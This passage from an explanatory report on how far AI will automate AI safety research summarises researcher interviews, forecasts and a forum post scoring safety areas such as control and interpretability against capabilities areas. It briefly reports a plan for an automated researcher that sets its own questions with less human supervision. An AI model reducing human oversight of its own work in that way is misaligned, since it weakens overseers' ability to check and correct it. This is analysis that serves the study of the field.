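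That estimate is a poor guide to safety work because it rests on two assumptions. The first is that a task's length measures its difficulty, which it does badly when nobody can check the result. Someone might need only an afternoon to decide whether ten reassuring studies share a mistaken theory, and the model would count that judgement as automated once AI could handle afternoon-long programming tasks. The second, more important assumption is that the list of tasks is fixed. The model can show how quickly AI would work through today's research, but it leaves out the new tasks on which the moving-target argument depends.

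Even so, the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero in the model, though it keeps shrinking. The number of researchers in the model is fixed, so they concentrate on the remaining tasks. In practice, a company could hire fewer researchers.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on 40-to-60-minute interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits. The interviews covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, whether companies would release the systems that did it, and what risks would follow.

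Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can generate plenty of both. A professor expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" once AI could run complete research cycles, and that companies would then try to remove people.

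In interviews, researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the systems, but they also have more reason to believe in the product, and people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join those companies. The interviews don't show how much each of these explains the difference.

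Of the 20 participants with a clear view on release, half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them. If the first group is right, the newest safety tasks will concern models that only company employees can use, and outside researchers might have few of those tasks to work on, however many there are.

These answers are weak evidence about how the whole field thinks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 took part, ten of whom came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviews also took place before most of the progress of 2026.

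Forecasts of specific events vary widely. In August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress, measured by the growth of effective computing power, would be three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't directly contradict each other, because they answer different questions and were made nine months apart, during a period of rapid progress. OpenAI plans an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and need less human supervision. Setting research questions is one of the jobs that many people expect to keep.

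### Whether safety research will lag behind

The order in which different kinds of research become automated may matter more to safety than the dates. If AI speeds up capabilities research first, new safety problems will arrive faster while people are still solving them at the old speed. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to predict the order in which five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research will progress ten times as fast as today because of AI.

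The post rates each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher numbers for work that AI can speed up more easily. The heaviest weights go to how clearly researchers can tell success from failure, and to whether a shortage of labour or of computing power holds the area back. The ratings combine the author's judgement with that of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
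|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software that lets models act as agents | 7.35 |
| Control (limiting the harm untrusted AI can do) | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability (reading models' internal workings) | 5.53 | Producing and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Later-stage training methods | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Early-stage training algorithms | 5.37 |
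| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

The two most heavily weighted factors favour automating different fields first. On feedback, safety research averages 3.4 and capabilities research 7.5, which favours starting with capabilities. On the shortage of labour, safety averages 8.1 and capabilities 4.5, because extra AI researchers help most where experiments need few chips. Doubling the weight on labour shortage would make the overall scores almost equal, at 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. The author spent about a week on the analysis and warns that it is sensitive to the weights.

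A commenter objected that the post underestimates how long capabilities tasks will become. To find out whether a new model is good at week-long projects, developers have to give it week-long projects or find a quicker substitute. The commenter argued that many areas of alignment research could still progress through tasks that take minutes or hours. This is true of simple tests of honesty, but not of the failures that Chen and colleagues worry about, which take a long time to appear.

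In the table, the safety areas most closely tied to new capabilities are the easiest to speed up. Tests for dangerous capabilities have to change whenever models learn to do something new, yet they get the highest score of any safety area and score higher than early-stage training algorithms. Alignment theory gets the lowest score of all ten areas, although it depends much less on the latest model. If the ratings are roughly right, keeping up with new models won't protect a safety researcher's job as well as working on questions with no clear test of success.

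### Whom to hire

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) predicted in March 2026 that AI would do nearly all "specified technical execution" within six to 12 months. This includes implementing a published method or running a standard set of tests on a new model. He advised a team that both does and funds alignment research against hiring or funding people mainly for such work.

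Africa expected people to keep doing formalisation, the work of turning a vague worry into a precise question, for longer. For example, someone has to define deception precisely enough to be confident that a test for it measures the right thing. He thought AI might make this work about twice as productive by September 2027 but would not replace people's judgement about which definition matters. He thought that deciding which research directions to pursue would probably be automated last.

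The parts of his timetable that can be checked have held up fairly well. His middle scenario had AI completing tasks of about 42 hours in October 2026, which is close to the task length of one working week reported that November. OpenAI's figures support him less, because people still had to help with most successful tasks of four to eight hours. Fixing an agent's mistakes is also execution work, and it requires someone who could have done the task.

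Many of those who expect people to stay in safety research, including Wen and colleagues and Hobbhahn, also expect them to move from execution to defining problems and judging results. The disagreement is over whether people hired for execution can make that move. Someone who has run many experiments has seen many of the ways they go wrong, which helps them judge an agent's results. Automating execution could leave newcomers with less of that experience, as automating entry-level work does in Ide's model.

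Africa's advice also concerns the value of senior researchers, which is a separate question from how many people the field needs. Suppose a project takes 900 hours of execution and 100 hours of defining the problem and judging the results. If AI takes over the execution, each person can support ten times as many projects. Total human hours stay the same only if the field runs ten times as many projects, which would require enough computing power and questions worth asking. If it runs three times as many, it needs 30% of the original human hours, and most of that work would go to people with skills that junior researchers don't yet have.

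AI may also take over the work that people are supposed to move into. Africa thinks better ways of checking claims about alignment could suddenly make formalisation easier to automate. His note also mentions one person's speculation that AI's research judgement might match people's by the end of 2026. His own forecast covers 18 months, so someone who began a two-year course in autumn 2026 would finish a year after the forecast period ends.
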